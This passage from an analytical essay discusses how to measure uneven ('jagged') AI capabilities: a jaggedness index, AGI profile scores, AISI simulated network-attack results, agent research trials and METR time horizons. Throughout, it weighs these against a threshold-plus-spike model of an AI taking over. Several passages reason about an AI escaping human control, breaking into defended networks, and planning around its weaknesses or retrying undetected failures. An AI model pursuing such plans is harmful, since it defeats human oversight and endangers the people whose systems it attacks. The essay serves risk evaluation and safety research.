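J = √( (1/N) × Σ (z_i − z̄)² )

where z̄ is their average. An AI that is equally far above or below people on every test has an index of 0, whether it is brilliant or hopeless.

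The paper uses two tests as an example. People averaged 6.24 on AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics competition, with a standard deviation of 3.5. They averaged 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

| AI | Maths score (z-score) | Puzzle score (z-score) | Average z-score | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (1.99) | 41% (−1.02) | 0.49 | 1.50 |
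| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (2.29) | 75% (0.47) | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tests, the index is half the distance between the z-scores, so Gemini 2.5 Pro gets (1.99 + 1.02) ÷ 2 = 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro is better at both tests, and its profile is smoother because it improved much more on the puzzles.

Morris and colleagues chose these tests only to illustrate the arithmetic. The example shows how much the index depends on the comparison group. The human maths scores come from people who enter a demanding competition, while the human puzzle scores come from ordinary crowd workers. If ordinary adults had taken the maths test, both models would look better at maths and therefore more jagged.

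The tests also have maximum scores, 15 on AIME and 100% on the puzzles, so z-scores can't exceed 2.50 and 1.57 respectively. An AI with full marks on both would still have a jaggedness index of 0.47.

### Is a jagged AI safer?

Morris and colleagues think uneven abilities (jaggedness) could make an AI either more or less dangerous. An AI with superhuman coding ability but little common sense might pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences, a risk they call the "Golem Problem". But a specialist AI with serious weaknesses may depend on people to fill the gaps in a complex plan, so they think it arguably poses less risk of escaping human control than an AI with more even abilities.

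They therefore recommend tracking both the spikes and the "floor", an AI's general level of ability. They expect an AI to need some minimum of memory or planning before great strength in mathematics has much effect on the world. They also suggest that a floor at the "Competent" level, combined with certain spikes, might bring dangers previously expected only from more advanced AI. This suggestion is close to the threshold-plus-spike model, though they present it as a possibility to investigate.

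The index can't test that possibility by itself. Imagine a plan that needs four skills, each with a z-score of at least 0, and suppose that a z-score of 5 in hacking is enough to overcome the defences. The AIs in this table are invented, with hacking listed first:

| AI | z-scores before clipping | Average after clipping | Jaggedness index | Threshold-plus-spike condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good hacker | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 1.30 | Not met |
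| Unstoppable hacker | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 1.30 | Met |
| Average, with one hopeless skill | 0, 0, 0, −3 | −0.75 | 1.30 | Not met |
| Brilliant at everything | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 3 | 0 | Met |
| Hopeless at everything | −3, −3, −3, −3 | −3 | 0 | Not met |

The two hackers have identical scores after clipping, although only one of them can beat the defences. A limit of 3 standard deviations above average is roughly the level of the best person in a thousand, whereas the expected best of everyone alive is more than six. Morris and colleagues clip the scores because one enormous value could otherwise swamp all the others, but clipping also hides how large that value was, which someone looking for a spike needs to know.

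The index also combines the weakest skill with all the others, so an evaluator can't tell from the result how weak that skill is. The full profile does show this, and Morris and colleagues present the index as a supplement to the profile. But even the full profile compares the AI with people rather than with what a particular plan requires. An AI that is worse than most people at bookkeeping may still be good enough for a plan that needs little of it, and one that hacks better than any human may still fail against a well-defended network.

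A score for each skill can also hide unevenness within that skill. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how an AI can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. Small changes in wording or formatting can be enough to cause the error.

### A profile with a zero in it

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues published a fuller profile in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, adapted the kinds of tests psychologists use on people, and gave each ability 10 of the 100 points.

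| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Seeing and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speaking | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

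GPT-5's total score was more than double GPT-4's, but it gained no points for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can therefore mislead, because an AI with 90 points and no lasting memory would still be badly impaired. They recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

They also explain how a strength can disguise a weakness. An AI that can't store new memories can use its working memory as a substitute by rereading a long record of its work each time. They say this is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. A takeover plan might well be such a task, though how much the weakness would matter depends on how far notes and files could replace memory.

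Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the totals using the same family of averages as the economists' formula for combining skills. GPT-5 scores 58% with the ordinary average (one point more than in the original), 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. The geometric mean is 16% only because Fourati replaced the zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number. Keeping the zero would make it 0%, and using a thousandth of full marks instead would make it about 31%. So the stricter averages show that GPT-5 is very weak in at least one ability, but the exact figure means little.

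Neither calculation can reveal a superhuman skill. GPT-5 already has the full 10 points in mathematics, and an AI that solves research problems no mathematician has solved would get the same score. The profile also leaves out physical skills and most professional expertise. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an AI able to wage cyberwar, cause a pandemic or sustain itself indefinitely could arrive before or after AGI, so the total can't show how close any of these abilities is.

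### Strong attacks on undefended networks

Some of the most impressive results of 2026 come from simulated attacks on computer networks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a practice network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that this would take people about 20 hours.

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. It couldn't finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system. But it got stuck on the ordinary computers in that simulation, so the failure is weak evidence of how skilled it is with industrial equipment.

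AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten and 26% to 88% for six, so the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. Still, the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one couldn't.

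AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes attacks that require chaining different capabilities over a long series of actions. But all of these capabilities belong to hacking, and the AI starts with access to the network. The simulations have no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI noted in July 2026 that its simulations still lacked these protections. The results provide evidence about c_k, the AI's skill at hacking, but not about s_k, the level it would need to overcome real defences.

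The American contractor Booz Allen came closer to testing that. It had 18 models attack a realistic company network and scored them on actions recorded in the network's logs, not on the models' own claims. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the network had defences and that only Claude Mythos reached the end. Booz Allen gave the models no supporting software, and adding some changed the ranking. A model's weak result on its own may therefore underestimate what it can do as part of a larger system. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has a commercial interest in the threat.

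AISI's shorter hacking tests have become too easy. Mythos Preview succeeded every time at all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, even with a fairly low limit on how much text it could process. AISI therefore can't tell from these results how much harder a task would have to be before the model started to fail.

### Good engineers, poor researchers

Companies train AIs heavily on work that a computer can check, such as code that either runs or doesn't. Open-ended research is a better test of judgement, because nobody can tell the AI exactly what counts as success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the papers' authors graded the agents' work.

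The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power for experiments, and full internet access. They did all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty computing environments. The experimenters stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing.

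One paper received 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the other 1 ("Strong Reject"). The reviewers criticised the choice of data and experiments, the conclusions and the writing. One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, and each spent less than half of its budget for using the model.

The agents had other AIs review their drafts, and many of the reviews raised the same faults that the human experts later found. But the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of fixing the study's design, which was the real problem. That would be a serious weakness in any long plan that can fail in unexpected ways, because the AI would need to change course after recognising a mistake.

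Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and found nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that the failures came from their choice of model or software.

They also asked colleagues for predictions beforehand. Nine of the 11 who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, which didn't happen. So even AI researchers misjudged which parts of the work would be hard for AI.

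OpenAI's research agents also still rely on people to direct them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

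The announcement is based on OpenAI's own measurements. It is about well-defined tasks, so it doesn't conflict with the NeurIPS experiment, where the agents had trouble deciding which approach to pursue and when to abandon it.

Newer agents may have improved. *FrontierCS 2* (October 2026), a test of computer science research and development, ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, followed by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. It compares each agent's code with a human reference solution, both on separate measures and by overall margin, then summarises the agent's strength as a single number. The ranking therefore can't show whether an agent leads because it is good at everything or outstanding at a few tasks. The test also measures progress on tasks with clear scores, where the agents in the NeurIPS experiment were already strong.

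### Half the time, or four times out of five

METR's time horizons are probably the best-known measure of how much an AI can do alone. METR gives an AI many tasks, mostly in software, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve showing how the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the AI has a 50% chance of success on this curve, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance.

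Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both, using METR's data as of 6 October 2026:

| AI | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |

Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, but to succeed 80% of the time it needs tasks about a tenth as long. METR fits a logistic curve, so each halving of task length multiplies the odds of success by a constant, about 1.5 for Opus 4.6. If the curve kept that shape, a 95% success rate would require tasks of about five minutes. This extrapolation could be badly wrong, but it shows how slowly reliability improves as tasks get shorter.

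Jaggedness could explain much of this. AISI notes that AIs struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. An AI that always succeeds at half of the 12-hour tasks and always fails at the rest has a 50% success rate, and so does one with an even chance of success on every attempt. In a takeover, an AI with fixed weaknesses could choose a plan that avoids them, if it knew what they were, while one that failed at random could try again whenever a failure didn't expose it.

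When a plan has several stages, the chances of success at each stage multiply, as in Kremer's model. An AI that succeeds at 80% of tasks instead of 50% is therefore about ten times as likely to complete five in a row. But a longer 50% horizon doesn't guarantee a similar gain in reliability. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is twice as long as GPT-5.2's, but its 80% horizon is only four minutes longer. Both comparisons are uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

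The results also depend on which tasks METR uses. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and new testing software, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, even though the models hadn't changed.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure new models late or skip them because its capacity is limited. The page's last logged update before October was in May, so it has no results for the models released over the summer.

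### What an informative test would report

These results come from different AIs, so they can't be combined into a profile of any one. Mythos Preview attacked the networks, Opus 4.8 did the research, and OpenAI reported on its own agents. The human comparison groups also differ, as they do in the experiments where AIs out-persuaded champion debaters.

A test of the threshold-plus-spike model would have to examine one AI and start from a specific plan. It would then report three results:

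- The lowest needed skill: how far the AI's weakest skill is above or below the minimum that the plan requires.
- The highest skill against actual defences: how often the AI's best form of attack works when defenders can notice it, respond and call for help.
- Both together: how often the AI succeeds at a task that requires the strong skill and the weak ones at the same time.

Researchers have parts of the first two results. The NeurIPS experiment shows how experts can judge skills that a computer can't score, and AISI is developing simulations with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. The third result is the hardest to get, and neither separate scores nor Uuk and colleagues' ratings of eight separate properties can replace it.

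Suppose an AI breaks into a defended network in 70% of attempts and, in a separate test, keeps a small company running for a month in 60%. Even if both rates stayed the same in a combined test, it could succeed at both anywhere from 30% to 60% of the time, depending on how often the failures coincided. If they were independent, the rate would be 42%. In practice, the rates would probably change. The break-in might alert the company's bank, or running the company might give the AI an innocent reason to contact its target.

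The tester would also have to record how much computing and human help the AI received. Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens, the most that AISI allowed. If an AI fails with a small computing budget, the tester may underestimate its skill.
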